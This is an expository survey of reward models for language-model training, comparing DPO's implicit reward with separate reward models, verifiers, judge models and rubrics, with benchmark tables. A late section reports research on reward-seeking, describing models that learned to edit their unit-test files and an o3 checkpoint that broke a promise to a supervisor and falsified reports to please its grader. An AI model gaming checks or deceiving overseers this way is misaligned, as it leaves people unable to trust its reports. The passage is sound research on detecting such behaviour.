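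The main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the hidden representations are frozen, that every training answer is a single token, that both kinds of reward model can fit the training data perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Under these assumptions, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of answers that never appeared in training, however long training lasts. A separate reward model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best linear boundary between the chosen and rejected training answers would rank correctly. This guarantee depends on the representations, so the separate model also fails if they don't separate good answers from bad.

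Real training changes the representations and uses longer answers, so the theorem describes a tendency but doesn't predict accuracy. The researchers therefore tested the idea by training every parameter. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned these pairs perfectly with both kinds of reward. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

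| Answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the order of the paraphrases. The wording of the test may have contributed. Both paraphrases that agreed begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected answers in the training data and none of the chosen ones. Training would have made "My" less likely as a first word and so lowered the reward of those two paraphrases. The theory predicts this kind of superficial cue, but other paraphrases might have produced a less extreme result.

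### Accuracy on real preference data

For a more realistic test, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, in separate runs, on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. To change the wording but keep the meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. For the models trained on mathematics, they used a second set of mathematics problems instead. They also tested the models on new domains, using mathematics and code for those trained on UltraFeedback's general requests, and general requests and code for those trained on mathematics.

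The margin in the table is the average distance between the scores of the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of all scores so that different scales are comparable.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, separate | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| General requests | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
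| General requests | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Mathematics | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The separate reward model did better than the implicit reward under every change of wording, and by 47 points on the second set of mathematics problems. The implicit reward scored 73.7% on that set after training on general requests but only 51.5% after training on other mathematics, seemingly because it had learned the surface features of the solutions in its training data.

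The implicit reward did as well as or better than the separate reward model when the domain changed. Its 10-point lead after training on general requests came from two of the three test sets. It scored 73.7% against 51.3% on one set of mathematics problems and 83.0% against 75.4% on code, and the two tied on the other mathematics set. After training on mathematics (the last row), both averages are near 50% because neither score transferred to general requests, but the implicit reward again led on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%. Razin, Lin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage open. Their results show that separate reward models do not always generalise better.

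The first row of the table also differs from the earlier study, in which the two scores were about equally accurate on familiar data. Razin, Lin and colleagues argue that even test pairs from the same dataset express similar content in new words, so testing on them is more like changing the wording than changing the domain. They also trained on only 2,000 pairs, for five passes, until the models ranked more than 99% of them correctly. This could matter too, because models that memorise so few examples see less varied wording.

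The separate reward model's larger margins are also an advantage, because a wider spread of scores gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee larger margins, since the separate model had them even where it was less accurate.

The researchers tested two other possible causes of the gap with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit reward uses the hidden representation of every token, while the linear head uses only the last token's, so they trained a linear head on the average across all tokens. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference policy. Neither change removed the gap.

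A third kind of reward model helps to locate the cause. It is given the prompt and the answer and asked whether the answer is good, and its score is the probability of the word "Yes". Like the implicit reward, it uses next-token probabilities, but it always scores the same word, whatever the answer contains. After training on general requests it reached 66.6% on new wording, as good as the linear head, and after training on mathematics it reached 91.8%. The problem therefore comes from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words, not from using the language model's output layer.

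A comparison in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Zhou and Li wrote four answers to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request so that only one style suited it. The reward model has to recognise which answer fits. For example, one prompt might call for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation to teenagers. They tested several models, including a separate reward model and a DPO-trained policy from the same family, both built on Llama-3.1-8B.

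| Test | Guessing | Tülu 3 reward model | Tülu 3 DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers | 50% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Best of four answers | 25% | 39.3% | 31.1% |

The separate model led in all four of the benchmark's areas, which were chat, writing, reasoning and safety. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled experiments, because Zhou and Li used published models instead of training both on identical data. Another limitation is that language models wrote all the answers and the tailored requests. Still, the result shows the gap in models that developers released, on a task where answers differ mostly in style.

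### Scoring reasoning step by step

Unlike the output of an ordinary linear head, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a developer can score an unfinished answer by stopping the sum at any point. The difference between two such scores rates the step between them. A reward model that rates individual steps is called a *process reward model*, and training one usually requires a label for every step. Yuan and colleagues obtained step scores using only labels for whether the final answer was right.

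They prove that the partial sum has a definite meaning. Writing $q_t$ for the sum up to token $t$,

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference policy might finish the answer. When β is very large, $q_t$ is close to the average reward of these endings, and when β is very small, it is close to the reward of the best one. Suppose half the endings have reward 1 and half have reward 0. Then $q_t$ is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. A low β therefore gives a high score to any partial solution that could still turn out well.

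To test the scores, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. They then used the step scores to choose among 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from three models, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time on average. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which estimates a label for every step by sampling many continuations, reached 47.8% on the same problems and took over 38 times as much computation to train as the least compute-intensive variant. The best public process reward models reached 49.1%.

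This shows that an implicit reward can score mathematical solutions well, including solutions from other models. The comparison didn't include a linear head trained on the same final-answer labels, so it doesn't show that the log-ratio works better than a linear head.

The model that was best at scoring solutions was poor at solving problems itself. The training reduced the share of test problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved from 45.2% to 25.8%. A version trained with a different loss, KTO, improved slightly to 46.6%, but it was the least accurate scorer of the main variants. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, skill at judging solutions did not match skill at writing them, but this time the training made the writing worse. A developer who wants both a good policy and a good scorer may have to run DPO twice with different settings, which removes much of the convenience of getting a reward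 model as a by-product of training the policy.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, found that step scores become less reliable when the format of the reasoning changes. They trained several reward models on solutions with explicitly marked steps, then tested them on choosing the best of several solutions in that format and on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first mistake in solutions written in a different format. In the table, Q-RM is an explicit reward model trained for token-level scores, and the last column is the researchers' own version of the implicit reward. Results for finding mistakes are F1 scores out of 100.

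| Base model | Choosing solutions: Q-RM | Choosing solutions: DPO | Finding mistakes: Q-RM | Finding mistakes: DPO | Finding mistakes: new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1% | 26.3% | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3% | 46.7% | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3% | 7.7% | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7% | 19.9% | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The DPO reward was within a point of Q-RM at choosing solutions. It was 3 to 10 points worse at finding mistakes on three of the four models and level on the other. The tests differ in both task and format, so the change of format may not explain the whole gap.

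Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to a mismatch between training and use. DPO constrains only the total log-ratio for a finished answer. If two steps total 2, the loss is the same whether they score 1 and 1 or 3 and −1, although the second split marks one step as a mistake. Their version trains the average log-ratio at every point in a solution to predict whether that solution ends correctly. It still needs only final-answer labels and a log-ratio of two models, yet it found mistakes at least as well as Q-RM on all four models. For this task, at least, much of the weakness came from DPO's training objective.

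The same pattern appeared in GRPO training that added step rewards to a verifier's verdict. Compared with the verifier alone, step rewards from DPO raised average accuracy on mathematics tests for two models and lowered it for the other two. The largest gain was 0.8 points, for Qwen3-8B, and the largest loss was 1.0 points, for Llama-3.2-3B. Step rewards from the new version improved all four models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

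## Where the reward comes from in online training

GRPO and online DPO need a score for every answer they train on, and people can't label answers fast enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a GRPO run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. Developers therefore rely on automatic scorers, mostly of the four kinds below. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt.

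| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Answer, plus a known result, tests or constraints | Usually 0 or 1 | Preparing the checks and running code | Rewards only what the program checks |
| Trained reward model | Prompt and answer | One number | Labels, training, and memory for another network | Misjudges answers unlike its training data |
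| Judge model | Prompt, answer and grading instructions, sometimes a reference answer | A grade or a preferred answer | Writing out a verdict on each answer | Favours long or flattering answers |
| Judge model with a rubric | The same, plus weighted criteria | A weighted average of grades | Writing rubrics and grading every criterion | Misses faults that no criterion covers |

### When a program can check the answer

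*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes several verifiers. The mathematics verifier puts the final answer into a standard form, compares it with the known result and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The code verifier runs the answer against test cases. The verifier for requests with explicit constraints returns 1 only if the answer meets every constraint.

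When a program can check the answer, a reward model adds little, because it could only predict the result of that check. DeepSeek used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks in R1 because the team had found that policies learn to exploit them in large runs and that retraining them takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained using only rewards for correctness and format, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

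Most of the work goes into preparing the checks. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that don't publish their original tests. It used a language model to write programs that generated candidate tests, then threw out tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that caught wrong ones. Running the tests also takes resources, and the Olmo 3 team sent code to a cloud service so that slow programs wouldn't hold up training.

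A verifier fails when it checks only part of what the task requires. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because its reward penalized neither fault. For R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. A policy may also tamper with the check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research trained with unit tests as the only measure of success, both of which learned to edit the test files.

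No program can check helpfulness, tone or most aspects of safety in this way. A program can confirm that a letter of condolence is under 200 words, but not that it is kind. A rule that rewards refusals would also reward refusing a harmless question about cleaning products. But a verifier can check safety rules about observable actions, such as whether a software agent deleted a file it was told to keep.

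### Reward models and judge models

DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1's general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order to offset any bias towards the first or second position. The team kept only pairs with a clear average difference and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

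The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Such labels give scores a common zero point across prompts, which preference pairs can't do. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the final summary shown to the user, while the helpfulness model scored only the summary.

Since a judge model supplied the helpfulness labels, DeepSeek could have used that judge directly during training. The main reason to train a reward model instead is speed. A reward model processes an answer once and returns a number, whereas a judge model generates a written response one token at a time. The judge in *Olmo 3*, Qwen3 32B, could write up to 2,048 tokens about each answer before giving a grade between 0 and 1. However, a judge model needs no extra training, and a developer can change the grading standard by editing the instructions.

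Some scorers combine the two approaches. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained V3's reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward, which helped reduce reward hacking on some tasks. V3 itself also judged answers to open-ended questions, and the team combined several of its votes.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC-Align* that judge models often favour long and flattering answers. Training against such a judge can make a policy's answers longer and more flattering without making them better. One remedy is to collect human labels for a small part of the data, measure the judge's error on that part, and subtract it from all the judge's scores. This removes the bias on average, but a small human sample makes the correction noisy.

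Frankel and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction. With plentiful judge labels, the best share is

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias in the training gradient, $n$ is the number of human-labelled examples in a batch, and $S$ is the noise per example that the judge's labels can't account for. With $B^2=0.01$ and $S=1$, the method removes 9% of the bias when a batch has 10 human labels and 50% when it has 100. It did better than earlier ways of mixing the two kinds of label in tests of reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

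### Scoring against a written rubric

Rubrics break one overall judgement into smaller ones. *PaperGym* (2026) credits the idea of using them as rewards to a 2025 paper by Gunjal and others, and describes separate criteria as easier to interpret than a single score. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports with GRPO, a judge model grades each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric reward is the weighted average

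$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of criterion $r$ and $s_r$ is its grade divided by 4. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1. An answer with grades of 4, 2 and 0 gets $(5+1.5+0)/9$, or 0.72, and one with grades of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0.44. A reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise would give both answers 0, so a group of such answers would provide no signal.

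*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares a graded rubric reward with a binary one by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In the graded runs, the researchers resampled groups whose responses all received the same score. They turned resampling off for the binary run because it would have hidden the stall they wanted to expose. The comparison can therefore show that training stalls with binary rewards, but not how well those rewards would work with resampling, which *DAPO* had already made available.

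A language model often writes the rubrics too. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received each request with seven existing answers, ordered from best to worst, and wrote three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The criteria stayed fixed throughout training, so they may miss mistakes that the policy makes later but that none of the seven answers contains.

A rubric's quality also depends on the knowledge of the model that writes it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model family's technical paper, reports that V4-Flash is well behind the larger V4-Pro on knowledge tests, so rubrics from V4-Flash are probably weakest where a criterion depends on specialist facts.

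If the judge grades each criterion separately, five criteria and eight answers per prompt require 40 grades instead of eight. *PaperGym* limits the amount of grading by first training the policy with guidance from a teacher model that can see the rubric. The judge scores answers against the rubric only in the GRPO stage that follows.

### How developers combine the sources

DeepSeek trained V3 with GRPO on prompts from programming, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. It scored answers with rules wherever possible and with a reward model otherwise. If a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model checked whether the policy's answer matched it. For creative writing, the reward model scored the answer without a reference.

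R1's final round of reinforcement learning still used rules to score reasoning tasks, and used the two reward models to score general requests. Only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps included general requests and preference-based rewards, because the team had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. This round raised the model's score from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard. Its AIME score, which earlier training had already raised, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

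The two large gains may overstate the improvement, because judge models score both benchmarks and the helpfulness model's labels came from a judge prompted in Arena-Hard's format. Some of the gain could reflect a better fit to that style of judging.

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the institute applied the recipe to OLMo 2. Before DPO began, twenty outside models and early versions of OLMo 2 wrote candidate answers, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random other answer became the rejected one.

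Reinforcement learning then started from the best DPO models, with prompts from mathematics and constrained instructions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that after the first round, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on two mathematics benchmarks than an earlier development version. The team then ran two more rounds, one on each benchmark's training questions.

*Olmo 3* kept the order but changed both stages. It built the DPO pairs for its reasoning model without a judge. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's answers are better. Further supervised training on the chosen answers alone lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, but DPO raised it from 70.3 to 72.9 by using the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

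The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. About 80% of the stage's 105,000 prompts had a rule-based check, and the judge model scored the rest, which were general chat prompts. The table shows how the stages affected the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. IFEval tests whether answers meet explicit constraints, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

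| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average of ten benchmarks | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

Using both stages gave the best average. DPO helped most with programming, while reinforcement learning helped most with constraints that a program can check. These scores come from one run of each kind, so differences of a point or two may be noise. No run put reinforcement learning before DPO, so the results support including both stages but provide little evidence about their order.

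*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) questions whether verifiable and open-ended tasks need separate stages. Its rubrics can include criteria that a program checks and criteria that a judge assesses, and one GRPO run covers both. If a program can check every criterion, the method becomes ordinary training with verifiers.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually assess a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training arbitrarily slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the strength of the training signal also depends on how far apart they are.

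Suppose a policy writes a good or a bad answer to each prompt with equal probability. Reward model A always scores good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.49. Reward model B scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but swaps the two scores on 20% of prompts. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per prompt, the initial push towards the good answer is a quarter of the score gap. This is 0.005 with A, while with B it is 0.2 on most prompts and −0.2 on the others, an average of 0.12. Training therefore starts 24 times as fast with B. After a long enough run without a KL penalty, however, the policy would be right on every prompt with A and on only 80% with B.

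Razin, Wang and colleagues measure the spread with the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score for that prompt, over answers drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is this variance averaged over prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times larger. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

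To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy. They also tested ArmoRM's own scores, and a version of those scores with the same rankings but smaller gaps. All the scores were on a common scale.

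| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Model trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Model trained on other models' answers only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

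The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Combining variance with accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94. (These correlations come from only six rewards, the five learned models and the perfectly accurate one with small gaps, so the negative figure isn't a general rule.)

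The spread of scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's answers well and give nearly equal scores to another's. In tests with public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the best reward model varied with the starting policy. The least accurate reward model had the largest score variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward.

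GRPO's original formula partly hides this problem by rescaling each group's scores, which can amplify noise. Dr. GRPO and the version in *Olmo 3* don't rescale, so a narrow spread of scores directly weakens their updates.

### Over-optimising a frozen scorer

A wide spread in scores speeds up learning, but a policy can also quickly learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. Making the small models larger or training them on more comparisons reduced the effect.

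Razin, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their longer runs. When they trained the policy on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward directly, and it sometimes fell. These problems tended to be worst with reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own.

Training against a verifier can also make a model worse at tasks the verifier doesn't check. When the Olmo 3 team trained a policy only on constraints that a program could check, higher scores on IFEval came with lower scores on AlpacaEval. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented this, because the judge model continued to reward well-written chat answers. The mixture gave a lower training reward in each domain than training on that domain alone, but benchmark results were as good or better, so the training reward was a poor guide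 to which run had produced the better model.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh samples, as in the later *DeepSeekMath* experiments. In the table above, training only on the policy's answers raised the reward model's accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered it on other answers from 76.2% to 63.0%. A half-and-half mixture kept most of the accuracy on both kinds of answers, which supports keeping some older data in each round.

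Developers can also combine several reward models in an *ensemble*. If three models give an answer 2.1, 1.9 and −0.5, the average is 1.2, but a cautious developer might use the lowest score. The policy then gains little from an answer that exploits a flaw in only one model. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out another advantage, that several models are less likely to all give a policy's answers nearly equal scores. However, ensembles require more computation, and models trained on the same labels may share the same flaws.

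The KL penalty also limits over-optimisation, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift from the starting policy but did not cap the total. The Olmo 3 team removed the penalty and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation. This may not hold when a learned reward model is the only source of reward, because most of the team's prompts had rule-based checks.

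### When training teaches a model to follow its grader

A policy can exploit a grader's flaw without representing the grader internally, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a different case, *reward-seeking*, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike when the grader rewards what developers want.

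To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then wrote code in the style their grader preferred, the grader's preference influenced their behaviour more than the users' did.

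The main tests used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less between checkpoints, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. Of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely, two showed a clear trend and two showed mixed results.

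In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. After reading documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, respectively. A second honesty test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

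Redwood Research's two test-editing models also sided with the grader more than their starting models did. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, because following the grader earns high rewards across many tasks. Their experiments don't compare training algorithms or reward sources, so they don't show whether PPO, GRPO or online DPO carries more risk. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would get.

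The remedies for over-optimisation may not help much here. Better scorers and a wider mix of tasks remove opportunities to earn rewards for bad answers. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward can earn the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, and training then cannot penalise the difference.

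## Reward models for evaluation and red-team scoring

DPO and IPO train a policy without a reward model, but developers still have to check whether a new version is better than the last, choose among sampled answers and look for harmful behaviour. These tasks require scoring far more text than people can read. A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward is poorly suited to them because it becomes less accurate when the wording changes, and different models word their answers differently. Developers can realistically use a separate reward model, a judge model or a *safety classifier*, which is trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

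### Comparing versions and filtering data

A Bradley–Terry reward model can be used to compare different models' average scores if every model answers the same prompts, even though the reward model has no fixed zero point for each prompt. Suppose all scores on one prompt are 5 points higher than on another. If model A's answers score 6 and 1 and model B's score 7 and 2, the extra 5 points raise both averages by 2.5, and B still leads by 1 point.

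Reward models also help developers select training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes *rejection sampling*, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and developers use the best ones for further training. The reward model only needs to rank answers to the same prompt. If developers instead kept every answer above a single score, they could favor prompts whose answers happen to score high.

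Using reward models to compare model families introduces another bias. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked the answers with reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own family slightly higher than the other groups did. This bias should matter less when a developer compares successive versions of one model.

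### How accurate reward models are

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model has to give the one correct answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

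The table compares the best reward model in the original results, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge model.

| Area | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
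| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

A small trained scorer thus beat a much more general model in every category except mathematics and Ties, and on Ties the two were about level. Judge models have improved since 2025, so the ranking may have changed.

A reward model that scores high on one benchmark can score poorly on another. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well scorers rank answers by how closely they follow instructions. The same Skywork model's rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.133 with the reference rankings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly.

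Tasks in which a model operates a computer are also hard for judge models to score. *OSReward* (2026) gives about 90% accuracy as a common minimum for a scorer used in training. The best judge it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

### Picking the best of several answers

If a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time. Best-of-N sampling returns a correct answer only if the scorer ranks one highest.

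Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its ability to pick the best of several answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on seven standard tests, then had 113 reward models pick the best. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of its picks. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones wrote so many correct answers that the choice mattered less, so the correlation may be lower for a strong policy.

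A scorer's overall correlation with quality is a less reliable guide. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which sounds useful. The measure that matters for selection is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

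$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers}-\text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21%. Most of the variation in its scores (74%) was between prompts, which doesn't help with choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied.

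Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked better, cutting ties from 60% to 4% and raising recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. Those pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg found that the gains did not always hold when choosing among four answers with a limited number of calls. Direct comparison also requires many comparisons for large groups, since 16 answers form 120 pairs.

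Trained reward models have an advantage here, because they learn from comparisons within a prompt and their scores rarely tie. Landesberg's main experiments cover only judge models, so they don't show how large this advantage is.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts about training

Benchmark accuracy is a much weaker predictor of results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tülu policy. The table shows four of them. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

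| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with a very bad reward model lowered that score, but reward models with benchmark scores of 49.8 and 67.9 produced almost the same result. The reward model in the last row was the best of the 17 on the benchmark and at picking answers, yet training with it brought almost no improvement. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between its base model and the policy. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run, also produced worse results than expected from their accuracy. For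 reinforcement learning, they therefore recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The best PPO run scored 60.7, compared with 60.3 for a Tülu model trained with DPO on the same preference data. So in this setup, a good reward model improved the final policy only slightly, though it was still useful for selection.

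Other benchmarks have also been poor guides to how reward models perform in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared the models' ranking on its benchmark with their ranking in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

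### Why the training scorer shouldn't grade the result

A policy that has over-optimised for its training scorer still gets high scores from it. *MedAD-R1* (2026) calls relying on those scores circular evaluation. The paper trains its medical model against one judge and uses three models from other families to evaluate it.

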